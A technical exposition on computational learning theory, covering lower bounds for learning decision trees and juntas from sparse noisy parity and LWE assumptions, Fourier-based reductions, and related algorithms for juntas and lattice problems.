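With d = 1000, ε = 0.4 and t = 16, there are 65,535 votes for each bit, and the correct combination of guesses gives the whole secret with probability above 60%. Because the correct combination is unknown, the solver produces a candidate secret for each of the 65,536 combinations and tests each candidate on a few hundred fresh examples, as in Prange's method. If no candidate passes, it starts again with new strings. The number of candidates grows only as d/(1/2 − ε)².

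*Learning a Function of R Relevant Variables* (Blum, 2003) gives another method, which never evaluates f at chosen inputs. The solver randomizes the first i bits of every example, for i = 0, 1, …, d, and the bit at which the learner stops doing better than chance is relevant. This resembles the test from the last section, which randomizes a single bit. Blum observes that the method works for every target that is 1 on exactly half of the inputs, not only parities.

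### The lower bound

Let T be the tree learner's running time. Servedio counts a learner as running in time T only if its hypothesis can also be evaluated in time T, so recovering the secret by simple voting takes at most on the order of T · d · log d steps. If T were d^o(h) for h that grows with d, the solver would find h-sparse secrets in time d^o(h), which would refute the sparse LPN conjecture. So if the conjecture holds, noise-tolerant learning of trees of depth h takes time d^Ω(h).

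The solver only evaluates f, so the bound applies to improper learners, including neural networks. The bound holds even for uniform inputs, so it also applies to distribution-free learners. Other lower bounds use the same step. For example, *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) notes that sparse parities are juntas, and derives a bound of d^Ω(k) for algorithms that must also test whether the inputs have the distribution they assume.

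A decision tree needs 2^h leaves to compute a parity of h bits. Trees with L = d leaves can therefore compute parities of log2 d bits, and the bound for learning such trees from noisy labels becomes d^Ω(log d) time. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm requires only the weaker assumption that noisy parities of log2 d bits cannot be learned in polynomial time.

For juntas, the bound is correct up to the constant in the exponent. The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) gives Gregory Valiant's d^(0.8k) as the best known time for learning k-juntas from examples with randomly flipped labels.

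### Theorem 14 and its gap

Agarwala and colleagues state a bound like this in Theorem 14, in the appendix to their study of multitask networks: if sparse noisy parity is hard, any algorithm for learning decision trees of depth h needs at least d^Ω(h) "time or examples". They do not mention label noise in the theorem, and they define learning using examples of the target function itself.

According to the two-sentence proof, a tree of depth h can represent a noisy parity problem whose answer has h ones, with leaves that "represent the solutions to the parity problem", and the result follows from the hardness of sparse noisy parity.

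A tree of depth h can represent the parity but not the noisy labels, because a tree always gives the same answer for the same input. Agarwala and colleagues define a tree earlier in the appendix as a sum over leaves with constant values. In LPN with η = 0.1, two inputs that reach the same leaf of the parity's tree get different labels 18% of the time.

With enough examples, almost certainly no other tree of the same depth fits the noisy labels either. For d = 1000 and h = 10 there are at most about 2^11,200 trees, and each agrees with any given noisy label with probability at most 0.9. The chance that a particular tree fits all of 75,000 labels is therefore at most 0.9^75,000, or about 2^−11,400, which is small enough to rule out nearly any chance that one of the trees fits. A learner whose guarantee covers only noise-free labels from a tree can return anything on such data.

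Gaussian elimination shows that the gap matters. Every tree in the proof is a parity, and elimination learns noise-free parities in polynomial time. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, describe a version that works under any input distribution. So an argument that uses only parities cannot show that noise-free trees are hard for every algorithm. (Other trees may still be hard, and Vardi proves lower bounds for noise-free trees under arbitrary input distributions by assuming that LWE is hard.)

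Later papers treat the noise-free case on uniform inputs as open. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) suggests that LPN might be a basis for a hardness bound in this case. The paper's reduction turns noisy parity into a noise-free problem about trees, but the inputs are no longer uniform and the learner must output a tree. In November 2026, Vardi still listed noise-free trees on uniform inputs as an open question. If the proof of Theorem 14 had covered noise-free trees, it would have settled this question in 2021.

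The theorem is correct with noisy labels, and its proof lacks only the step that recovers the secret from the hypothesis. The theorem also holds for trees with random leaves, where a leaf outputs 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1 rather than a fixed answer. In *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*, Chen and Moitra (2018) study trees in which some nodes send an input left or right at random with unknown probabilities, a class that includes trees with random leaves. They explain that the classic tree algorithms fail on this class because those algorithms look for a short description that accounts for most of the labels.

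Their own algorithm, which works on uniform inputs, learns a tree with L leaves and at most s random steps on any path in time d^O(s + log L) · poly(1/ε), and gets within ε of the lowest possible error. A noisy parity of h bits is such a tree, with 2^(h+1) leaves and one random step at the end of each path. The algorithm therefore takes time d^O(h) for fixed ε, and if the sparse LPN conjecture is true, no algorithm can improve the log L in the exponent by more than a constant factor. *Learning stochastic decision trees* (2021) also gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for trees with random nodes, one that tolerates adversarial label errors.

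### Hiding the noise in extra input bits

Chen and Moitra point out that the random steps in such a tree may come from variables that the learner cannot observe. If the tree could read those variables, it would be deterministic, which suggests repairing Theorem 14 by adding them to the input.

For example, take three extra bits z1, z2 and z3, and let the label be

y = s·x + z1·z2·z3 (mod 2),

where s·x is the parity of the h secret bits. A deterministic tree of depth h + 3 computes this label. The product is 1 on an eighth of the inputs, so a learner that ignores the extra bits sees exactly a noisy parity with η = 1/8.

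But the solver cannot turn LPN examples into examples of this tree. It would have to fill in the extra bits so that all three are 1 exactly when the label is wrong, but it does not know which labels are wrong. If it filled them in at random, they would be independent of the errors, and the labels would be as noisy as before.

The reverse reduction is easy. Deleting the extra bits from noise-free examples of the tree leaves ordinary LPN examples, so an LPN solver could learn the tree. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) cites the general result that learning k-juntas on uniform inputs, with or without noise, reduces to learning noisy parities of k bits. This gives an upper bound on the difficulty of learning noise-free trees, but the repair needs a lower bound.

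These particular trees are easy to learn. A learner can guess which input bit is z1 and keep only the examples where that bit is 0. If the guess is right, the product is always 0 on those examples, so their labels are a parity without noise, which Gaussian elimination finds. The learner has only d + 3 positions to try and can check each guess on a few fresh examples. The procedure takes polynomial time for every h.

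Mossel and colleagues give a method that keeps every example. The label is a polynomial of degree 3 modulo 2, so the learner can treat products as unknowns, as Arora and Ge do, and run elimination on about d³/6 of them.

The guessing attack works whenever a function of c extra bits determines the errors. The learner guesses the c positions and keeps the examples where those bits match one fixed pattern. The error is then the same in every remaining example, so elimination works. This takes about d^c · 2^c · poly(d) steps, which does not depend on h. For the time to reach d^Ω(h), c has to grow in proportion to h.

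Many extra bits are not enough either. One correct guess makes a product of any number of bits zero, and an error that is a parity only makes the hidden parity longer. The errors have to come from a function whose value stays uncertain until the learner knows many of its bits, and which is not a low-degree polynomial modulo 2.

Mossel and colleagues proved a limit on how well any such construction can work. Every function of k bits is either a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most about 0.3k, or correlated with the parity of some set of fewer than about 0.7k of its bits. Elimination can learn the low-degree polynomials, and a search over small sets of bits can find the correlations, so learning noise-free k-juntas on uniform inputs takes at most about d^(0.7k) time. Valiant later reduced this to d^(0.6k), according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie*, compared with his d^(0.8k) for noisy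 labels. The exponent is still proportional to k, so a lower bound of d^Ω(k) for noise-free juntas remains possible.

### Blum's parity and majority

A majority is a better source of errors than a product. In 1993 Avrim Blum and three colleagues proposed a junta that uses a majority, and Blum included it in a 2003 list of open questions with cash prizes. The junta's k relevant bits are divided into two sets, A and B, and its label is the parity of the bits in A plus the majority of the bits in B, modulo 2. The labels contain no noise, and a decision tree of depth k computes them.

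Take A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {4, 5, 6}. On the input 011101001010, the first three bits contain two ones, so their parity is 0. The next three bits are 1, 0 and 1, so their majority is 1 and the label is 1.

One attack is to guess A, which takes about d^|A| attempts. Subtracting the parity of A from the labels leaves the majority of B, and the bits of B are easy to find because each agrees with that majority more than half of the time. Another attack is to guess half of the bits in B and keep only the examples where they are all 0. The majority is then 0, and elimination finds the parity. This takes about d^(|B|/2) attempts. Both attacks take about d^(k/3) attempts when A has k/3 bits and B has 2k/3. In 2003, Blum knew of no faster attack.

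For d = 1000, with five bits in A and eleven in B, there are 8 × 10^12 possible choices of A. Trying them all is a lot of work, but there are far fewer of them than the 4 × 10^34 ways to choose all sixteen relevant bits.

If the learner guesses just one of the eleven bits in B and keeps the examples where it is 0, the majority is 1 in only 38% of them. The labels of those examples are a noisy parity of the bits in A, with η = 0.38, so a fast algorithm for sparse LPN would learn Blum's junta quickly. Nobody has shown the converse, so the LPN conjecture is not known to imply that the junta is hard.

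The hardness of learning the junta has to be a separate assumption. If learning it takes time d^Ω(k), then learning noise-free trees of depth h on uniform inputs takes d^Ω(h), and learning those with d leaves takes d^Ω(log d). This follows immediately because the junta is such a tree, but for the same reason the assumption nearly restates the conclusion. There is also less evidence for it than for LPN.

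Blum offered $500 for an algorithm that learns this junta in polynomial time when k = O(log d), and $1,000 for one that learns every junta with log2 d, or even log2 log2 d, relevant bits. He also offered $100 for learning all k-juntas in time d^(0.666k) and $200 for d^(0.499k). Valiant's exponent of 0.6k meets the $100 target but not the $200 one.

Blum's junta shares some of the properties that make LPN a convincing hard problem. As with sparse secrets, no choice of relevant bits is harder than a typical one. When B has an odd number of bits, the label is 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so Blum's method of replacing bits with random ones applies. An algorithm that predicts the label only slightly better than chance could therefore be used to find all the relevant bits.

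Most juntas are much easier to learn. Mossel and colleagues calculate that a random function of the k relevant bits is correlated with every one of them, except with probability about k/2^(k/2). When it is, a learner can find the bits individually in time polynomial in d and 2^k. Blum writes that the hard cases seem to be functions "similar to parity functions, but not exactly".

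## How a solver for noisy parity would learn decision trees

A fast algorithm for noisy parity would also learn decision trees if the inputs are uniform. Every function of d bits is a weighted sum of parities, and for a small tree, a limited number of short parities account for nearly all of the weight. A learner that has found those parities can predict the tree's labels. The slow step is finding them, which the noisy parity algorithm could do quickly.

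### A tree as a sum of parities

To write a function as a sum of parities, replace the bit 0 with +1 and the bit 1 with −1, in inputs and labels alike. Adding bits modulo 2 then becomes multiplication, so the parity of x1 and x3 is the product x1·x3. Every function f with values ±1 equals exactly one sum of the form

f(x) = Σ c_S · χ_S(x),

where S runs over all 2^d sets of input bits and χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. This sum is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers c_S are its Fourier coefficients. On uniform inputs, c_S is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x), so f agrees with the parity χ_S on a fraction (1 + c_S)/2 of inputs. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

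Take the tree that reads x1 at the root, then outputs x2 if x1 was 0 and x3 if x1 was 1. The factor (1 + x1)/2 is 1 on the left branch and 0 on the right one, and (1 − x1)/2 is the reverse, so

f = (1 + x1)/2 · x2 + (1 − x1)/2 · x3 = ½·x2 + ½·x3 + ½·x1x2 − ½·x1x3.

The coefficient of x2 is ½, so the tree agrees with x2 on 75% of inputs. They always agree when x1 is 0 and agree half of the time when x1 is 1.

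In a larger tree, a leaf at depth ℓ contributes a product of ℓ such factors. This product expands into a sum of 2^ℓ parities with coefficients of ±2^−ℓ, whose absolute values add up to 1. For a tree with L leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients therefore add up to at most L, a bound that Servedio credits to Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour.

Long parities contribute little to the tree. Cutting it off at depth log2(L/ε) and outputting 0 (halfway between the two labels) wherever a branch was cut changes the output on less than a fraction ε of inputs. The shortened tree contains no parity of more than log2(L/ε) bits, so the squared coefficients of all longer parities in the original tree add up to less than ε. Parities with coefficients below ε/L also contribute little, because the squares of those coefficients add up to at most (ε/L)·L = ε.

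At most L²/ε parities remain. A learner that knows them can output the sign of their sum, weighted by their coefficients, which is wrong on at most a 2ε fraction of inputs. For L = 32 and ε = 0.1, it needs at most 10,240 parities of at most eight bits each. At least one short parity (possibly the empty one, which is constant) has a coefficient of at least 1/(2L) in absolute value, so for L = 32, it or its opposite agrees with the tree on at least 50.8% of inputs.

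### The low-degree algorithm

In 1989, Nathan Linial, Mansour and Noam Nisan published the simplest way to find these parities. Their low-degree algorithm estimates the coefficient of every parity of up to log2(L/ε) bits by averaging f(x)·χ_S(x) over a sample, which takes time d^O(log(L/ε)). With d = 1000, L = 32 and ε = 0.1, it computes 2.4 × 10^19 averages to find at most 10,240 useful parities.

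The algorithm can use the same examples to estimate every average, and if it discards the small estimates, a number of examples polynomial in L/ε and log d is enough. Random label noise multiplies every coefficient by 1 − 2η, so the same method works with more examples. Parities are the worst case because a parity of k bits has only one nonzero coefficient, so the averages for other sets of bits don't help the learner find those k bits.

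A learner that can choose its inputs avoids this search. Kushilevitz and Mansour extended the Goldreich–Levin method to find all the large coefficients of a tree in time polynomial in d, L and 1/ε. For random examples, the bound has barely improved. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still gives a running time of d^O(log(L/ε)) for a learner that must also check whether its inputs look uniform.

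### Turning the rest of the tree into random noise

The labels of the small tree above look like a noisy copy of x2 with η = 0.25. But the errors are not random, since they all occur where x1 = 1, and an LPN solver is guaranteed to work only when errors are independent of the input. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) gives a four-step method for producing examples with random errors.

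1. **Square the coefficients.** The learner adds two examples modulo 2, labels included. The average label for a given sum is again a weighted sum of parities, now with coefficients c_S². In the small tree, the four coefficients become ¼ each. For any f, they now add up to 1.
2. **Remove the constant term.** Half of the time, the learner leaves an example as it is. Otherwise it keeps the input but attaches the opposite of the label of another, independent example. The constant terms cancel, and all other coefficients are halved, to ⅛ in the small tree.
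3. **Isolate one parity.** The learner picks a random set R of positions. In each example, it flips all the bits in R with probability ½ and keeps the label. Parities that contain an odd number of bits from R cancel out, and the others stay as they were. In the small tree, R = {1, 3} eliminates x3 and x1x2. A further set that contains 3 but neither 1 nor 2 eliminates x1x3, which leaves only x2.
4. **Solve and check.** The learner runs the LPN solver on the new examples and tests the parity it returns on fresh examples of the tree.

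After the third step, the average label for any input x is exactly ⅛·x2. Each label is therefore x2, flipped independently with probability 7/16, whatever the other bits are. In a larger tree, a given parity survives r random sets with probability 2^−r. If the target parity survives, each other parity still has only a 2^−r chance of surviving, so almost none of them remain. The learner repeats the procedure with new sets until the target survives with almost no others.

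The remaining parities don't interfere with the solver if their total weight is too small for it to detect. A solver that uses m examples cannot reliably detect a total weight below about 1/m, so 2^r must be on the order of m, and the learner needs about m attempts. If the solver runs in time T, finding one parity takes time on the order of T·m.

### Why the noise rate comes close to one half

A parity with coefficient θ in the original function ends up with coefficient θ²/2, so its noise rate η is ½ − θ²/4. This is tolerable when θ is large. If an adversary corrupts a tenth of a parity's labels, for example, θ is 0.8 and η is 0.34. A tree's coefficients can be much smaller, because their squares sum to 1 and that total may be spread over many parities.

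To learn a k-junta, the learner finds all of its nonzero coefficients, and the smallest may be only about 2^−k. Feldman and colleagues skip the squaring step here because there are at most 2^k nonzero coefficients, few enough for the random sets to separate without it. The solver must learn parities of at most k bits, at noise rates that can come within about 2^−k of ½. For k = 10, the rate can be as high as 0.4995. Each label carries so little information at that rate that identifying ten bits out of a thousand takes over 100 million examples, compared with 150 at η = 0.1.

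A solver for noisy parity could also be used to learn DNF formulas, which output 1 when at least one of their terms holds. Each term is an AND of bits or their negations. The coefficients of a DNF formula can have a very large total weight, so the learner can't just collect the large ones. It uses boosting instead, which repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs the learner still gets wrong. For any such weighting, some parity is correlated with a formula of L terms. The solver has to handle parities of O(log(L/ε)) bits at noise rates within about (ε/L)² of ½.

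A tree with L leaves is a DNF formula with at most L terms, one for each leaf labeled 1, so this result includes trees. A University of Washington announcement (2007) of a talk on the work lists decision trees alongside juntas and DNFs. Because a tree's total weight is bounded, trees can also be learned more directly, without squaring or boosting. The learner looks for every parity of up to log2(L/ε) bits with a coefficient of at least ε/L, and the noise rate is at most ½ − ε/(4L). For L = 32 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 0.4992.

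All these reductions still work when the original labels contain random noise. The journal version, *On Agnostic Learning of Parities, Monomials, and Halfspaces* (2009), places them in the wider setting of agnostic learning, where a learner must do nearly as well as the best function in a class, whatever the labels are.

### Faster algorithms for juntas

In 2006 the reduction did not speed anything up, because Feldman and colleagues knew of no better way to solve sparse LPN than exhaustive search. An algorithm by Grigorescu and colleagues later lowered the exponent, but the improvement shrinks as the noise rate approaches ½. At the noise rates that 10-bit juntas produce, the algorithm lowers the exponent by only about 0.1%.

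Gregory Valiant's sparse LPN algorithm, from *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, was the first to help substantially. Its exponent does not depend on the noise rate. Combined with the reduction, it learns DNF formulas with L terms, and hence trees with L leaves, in time about d^(0.8·log2(L/ε)). The previous exponent was close to log2(L/ε).

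Juntas without noise allow a further saving, which starts from the algorithm of Mossel and colleagues. Suppose that a junta is 1 on exactly half of the inputs and has no nonzero coefficient on fewer than t bits. Add the parity of all k relevant bits to it modulo 2. In ±1 form this is a multiplication, and it moves the coefficient of each set S to the set of relevant bits outside S. The new function therefore has no coefficient on more than k − t bits, so as a polynomial modulo 2 its degree is at most k − t. Adding the parity back changes only terms of degree 1. (Unbalanced juntas need a separate argument.)

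The learner can try all parities of up to αk bits and, if none is correlated with the labels, run elimination on products of up to (1 − α)k bits. The search takes time d^(αk). Elimination takes d^(ω(1−α)k), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps). The two running times are equal at α = ω/(ω + 1). Once the learner finds one relevant bit, it fixes that bit's value and repeats the procedure to find the others.

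Valiant replaces the search with his LPN algorithm, which reduces the running time of this step to d^(ωαk/3). The best balance is then α = 3/4, which gives a total exponent of ωk/4.

These exponents fell in October 2026, when OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives the previous bound as 2.371177 and turns the proof into an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives a version that works over every field, including the integers modulo 2, which elimination uses.

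| Method on uniform inputs | Label noise | Exponent of d | With ω = 2.372 | With ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | yes | k | k | k |
| Valiant | yes | ωk/3 | 0.79k | 0.75k |
| Mossel and colleagues | no | ωk/(ω + 1) | 0.70k | 0.69k |
| Valiant | no | ωk/4 | 0.59k | 0.56k |

The new bound lowers the usual exponents of 0.8k and 0.6k, but they are still proportional to k. Faster matrix multiplication cannot change that, since even ω = 2, the lowest possible value, would give 0.5k for juntas without noise, slightly above the 0.499k for which Blum offered $200.

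### Why the two problems are not exactly equivalent

The two reductions together come close to an equivalence. Suppose that tree learners and parity solvers must both handle every noise rate η below ½, in time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). Then, on uniform inputs, trees with polynomially many leaves can be learned in polynomial time if and only if noisy parities of O(log d) bits can, even though these parities are a tiny part of the class of trees.

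This argument fails at a fixed noise rate. A tree learner for η = 0.1 gives a parity solver for η = 0.1, but learning trees this way requires a solver for noise close to ½. Since a learner can add noise but not remove it, a fast LPN algorithm for η = 0.1 would refute the usual conjecture without necessarily giving a fast way to learn trees. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that researchers conjecture LPN to be hard even when η is only about 1/√d, but a solver for that rate would be even less useful for learning trees. For trees without label noise, only the reduction from trees to parities is known.

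A related problem has no such gap. In a k-junta distribution, the probability of a string depends on only k of its bits, and the learner has to estimate the probabilities from unlabeled strings. Lorenzo Beretta proves in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* that this is as hard as learning noisy k-bit parities at a noise rate of ½ − 2^−O(k), up to factors polynomial in 2^k and d. To turn LPN examples into such a distribution, the solver keeps only the inputs labeled 0, which makes strings with even parity on the k secret bits slightly more common. The equivalence holds because a junta distribution can be almost uniform, so it can encode a parity however noisy the labels were.

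The lengths of the parities also differ slightly. A tree with L leaves can compute parities of at most log2 L bits, but learning it to within error ε may require a solver for parities of log2(L/ε) bits. Both numbers are far below the roughly d/2 relevant bits of a typical dense secret, so a fast tree learner would not threaten cryptography based on dense LPN. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which improves the exponent for dense secrets from d to d/log d, has no known counterpart for sparse ones. Beretta describes finding one, with running time d^(k/log k), as a major open problem. If such an algorithm also tolerated noise close to ½, it would learn polynomial-size trees in time d^O(log d/log log d), faster than any known algorithm.

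The largest difference is that the reduction from trees to parities relies on uniform inputs at nearly every step. Under another distribution, the sum of two inputs may follow a different distribution from the inputs, and different parities may be correlated. Some parity still agrees or disagrees with the tree slightly more than half of the time, because the coefficients add up to at most L on every input. But that parity may contain as many bits as the tree's longest path, since the inputs may be concentrated on the deepest leaves. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) gives an algorithm that finds nearly the best predictor of this kind under any distribution, but takes time 2^O(d/log d), far more than Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm needs for a tree of polynomial size. So even a very fast LPN solver might leave decision trees hard to learn under other distributions.

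## Trees without label noise: lower bounds from other assumptions

The LPN conjecture gives no lower bound for learning trees when all labels are correct, which was the gap in Theorem 14. The known lower bounds for this case are based on public-key encryption or, for learners that must output a tree, on NP-hard problems.

### Ciphertexts as labeled examples

In a public-key encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt a bit, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore produce correctly labeled examples of the decryption function by encrypting random bits, with each ciphertext as an input and the encrypted bit as its label. A learner that can predict the bit in a fresh ciphertext breaks the scheme, whatever kind of hypothesis it uses. This argument gives a lower bound for small trees only if decryption reads very few bits of the ciphertext.

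Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson constructed a public-key encryption scheme of this kind in 2010. In outline, it stretches a random seed into a longer string in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. The public key lists which seed bits determine each output bit. The secret key is a small group of output bits that together depend on unusually few seed bits. Suppose that 30 output bits depend on only 10 seed bits. Stretched seeds can then produce at most 2^10 of the 2^30 patterns on those 30 bits, so 30 truly random bits match one of these patterns with probability at most one in a million. The sender encrypts a 1 as a stretched seed and a 0 as a random string, and the key holder checks whether the 30 bits match a pattern that a stretched seed can produce. The group needs only O(log d) of the d output bits, so a decision tree with polynomially many leaves can decrypt.

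The scheme is secure under two assumptions. One is that such "local" generators exist, meaning that stretched seeds look random to anyone who has no special group to check. The other is that nobody can efficiently detect the group, which Vardi relates to the problem of finding a dense patch planted in a random hypergraph. (A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two points. Here each output bit is a link that joins its seed bits.)

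Applebaum and colleagues had introduced this pair of assumptions, so others kept looking for a proof from a more widely studied assumption. In 2016, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn if random satisfiability formulas are hard to refute. But a small DNF formula may need a very large tree, so their result does not imply that trees are hard to learn. Servedio's 2025 survey still listed the problem for trees as open.

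### Decryption that reads few bits

In November 2026, Vardi gave a proof that assumes learning with errors (LWE) is hard, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The proof builds on an encryption scheme by Oded Regev that is secure if LWE is hard. In LWE, the secret s is a list of n numbers modulo q. Each sample is a random list a together with b = a·s + e (mod q), where the error e is small. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which b is random too.

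Take n = 4, q = 16 and s = (3, 14, 5, 9), which is far too small to be secure. The public key is a list of LWE samples. Two of them might be

a = (2, 7, 1, 12), b = 10
a = (5, 0, 11, 3), b = 1

The exact values of a·s are 9 and 1, so the errors are 1 and 0. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of samples and, if the bit is 1, adds q/2 = 8 to the total of the b values. If the sender selects these two samples to encrypt a 1, the ciphertext is u = (7, 7, 12, 15) and w = 10 + 1 + 8 = 3 (mod 16). The key holder computes u·s = 10 and subtracts it from w, which gives 9 (mod 16). Since 9 is closer to 8 than to 0 (or 16), the bit is 1.

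Rounding removes the errors as long as their sum is small compared with q, so LWE can produce noise-free labels. LPN cannot produce them because q = 2, which makes an error as large as the signal. The reduction uses q = n² and errors of about √n. When n is large, for all but a tiny fraction of keys, every selection of samples has a total error below q/8, so every encryption has the correct label.

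Decryption still depends on all 20 bits of the ciphertext. To make it depend on fewer, the reduction replaces u with tables of partial sums. It splits u into the blocks (7, 7) and (12, 15). For each of the 256 pairs (a, a′), the first table lists 7a + 7a′ (mod 16) and the second lists 12a + 15a′ (mod 16). The tables cover every possible secret, so building them does not require knowing it. Someone who knows the secret looks up (3, 14) in the first table and finds 7, then looks up (5, 9) in the second and finds 3. The sum is u·s = 10, as before.

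With w, the input has 513 numbers, or 2,052 bits, but decryption reads only three of them, or 12 bits. The positions of these 12 bits depend only on the secret, so they are the same in every ciphertext. Decryption is therefore a 12-junta on 2,052 bits, and a tree of depth 12 computes it. In the full construction, rounding the table entries saves more bits.

### From a tree learner to an attack on LWE

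Suppose a learner for such trees has error at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. An attacker must decide whether a given list of pairs consists of LWE samples or random pairs. The attacker treats the list as a public key, encrypts many random bits with it, expands the ciphertexts into tables, and gives the labeled examples to the learner. The attacker then encrypts one more random bit and uses the learner's hypothesis to predict it.

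If the pairs are LWE samples, a small tree computes every label, and the prediction is right with probability at least about 0.81. If the pairs are random, the prediction is right only about half the time, because the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit. The list is long enough that there are at least 2^(2n) times as many possible selections as possible ciphertexts. The total of a random selection is therefore almost perfectly uniform, and adding q/2 to one of its numbers leaves it so. Repeating the test with fresh bits distinguishes the two cases.

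Like the bound from LPN, this argument covers improper learners. Boosting extends it to learners whose error is below ½ by only 1/poly(d). The argument does not cover learners that can choose their inputs, because choosing an input amounts to asking the key holder to decrypt a chosen ciphertext.

### How strong the bound is

Longer blocks mean fewer tables, but a table for a block of t numbers has q^t = n^(2t) entries. If the input has room for d bits, t can be about log d/(2 log n), which leaves about J = 2n·log n/log d tables. Decryption reads on the order of J·log J bits. For a tree with at most d leaves, this must not exceed log2 d, so log d has to be about √n·log n, ignoring constants. Solving for n gives

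n ≈ (log d/log log d)².

A learner that runs in time 2^o(n) would give an equally fast attack on LWE, up to lower-order factors. In terms of d, Vardi's theorem is therefore that, if LWE has no 2^o(n)-time distinguisher, nobody can learn trees with at most d leaves in time

d^o(log d/(log log d)²).

The Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm takes time d^O(log d), so its exponent and the lower bound's differ only by a factor of (log log d)². The lower bound is uninformative for inputs of realistic size. At d = 1000, log2 d is about 10 and (log2 log2 d)² is about 11, so the lower bound's exponent is below 1 even before accounting for constants.

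Ruling out polynomial-time learners requires a much weaker assumption. Such a learner would break LWE in time 2^O(√n·log n), so it is enough to assume that no attack on LWE runs in time 2^O(n^0.51). The stronger assumption rules out polynomial time even for trees with far fewer than d leaves. It applies to trees with 2^k leaves, provided that k grows faster than log log d · log log log d.

The inputs are very unusual, however. In the small example, 20 bits determine all 2,052 bits, and a uniformly random string would almost never form valid tables. Without the tables, decryption would again depend on every bit of u. The theorem therefore rules out a fast learner that works for every input distribution, but not one that works for uniform inputs or for the data people collect in practice. The uniform case remains open, and the best support for a lower bound is still a direct assumption, such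 as the one about Blum's parity-and-majority junta.

### How safe the LWE assumption is

The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm also works for LWE, but for q = n² its running time is 2^O(n). A block of b numbers has q^b possible values instead of 2^b, which adds a factor of log n to the exponent and cancels the factor of log n that the algorithm removes for parity with noise.

Newer algorithms come closer to refuting the assumption. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n + o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes LWE samples on an ordinary computer in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), which is 2^o(n). The algorithm needs either errors smaller than any fixed power of n or a modulus larger than any fixed power of n. The tree reduction meets neither condition, since its errors are about √n and its modulus is n², but the stronger assumption is already false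 for parameters not very far from these. Extending the algorithm to the reduction's parameters would remove the near-optimal exponent. It would not make polynomial-time learning possible again, because 2^(n/ln ln n) is much slower than 2^(n^0.51).

Unlike LPN, LWE is also supported by a reduction from a lattice problem. Regev proved that a fast LWE solver would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space). If quantum computers cannot do this in time 2^o(n), both versions of the LWE assumption are true.

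Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which Anthropic released on November 30, 2026 (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The paper's title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that the algorithm solves RingLWE and ModuleLWE, versions of LWE whose random numbers follow a repeating pattern. Standards bodies had chosen these versions because they allow shorter keys.

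A structured lattice of this kind with rank r consists of r blocks of n coordinates each. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson gives the running time as n^O(log n) for any fixed rank, but exponential in a polynomial of r. An ordinary lattice has no repeating pattern, so its blocks have size one and its rank is the full dimension, which makes the bound exponential and therefore no improvement. Press reports quoted by Tsai agree that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices or conventional attack on the main lattice-based systems.

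The algorithm therefore does not refute Vardi's assumption, which concerns ordinary computers and LWE without structure. The worst-case support for the assumption also still holds, because it concerns arbitrary lattices. An algorithm whose running time was also quasi-polynomial in the rank would remove that support. The classical assumption could still be true in that case, but the evidence for it would be a record of failed attacks, as it is for LPN.

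### Learners that must output a tree

The LWE bound also applies to proper learners, since a proper learner is a learner that must output a decision tree. Separate bounds for proper learners are still useful because they can rely on weaker assumptions, and because some hold even when the learner has full access to the target.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, give the learner a circuit that computes the target and a program that generates the inputs, so the only difficulty is finding a small tree. They start from Set-Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element of a universe.

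A simple construction connects set cover to decision trees. Given d sets, each element becomes a d-bit input with label 1, where each bit is 1 if the corresponding set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The all-zero input gets label 0. In a tree that labels all these inputs correctly, every element must leave the path of the all-zero input somewhere, so for each element the path reads the bit of some set that contains it. The sets whose bits are read on this path therefore cover the universe. Conversely, a cover of k sets gives a tree with k + 1 leaves that reads their k bits one after another.

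This tree's size changes little if the smallest cover has slightly more than k sets instead of k. Koch and colleagues increase the difference in size by using ℓ input bits for each set. If k sets are enough, the target depends on only kℓ bits. If every cover has more than k′ sets, the number of leaves in a tree, or terms in a DNF formula, must be exponential in k′ℓ to come close to the target. "Close" means an error of at most 1/d. The error must be this small because missing a single element may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs.

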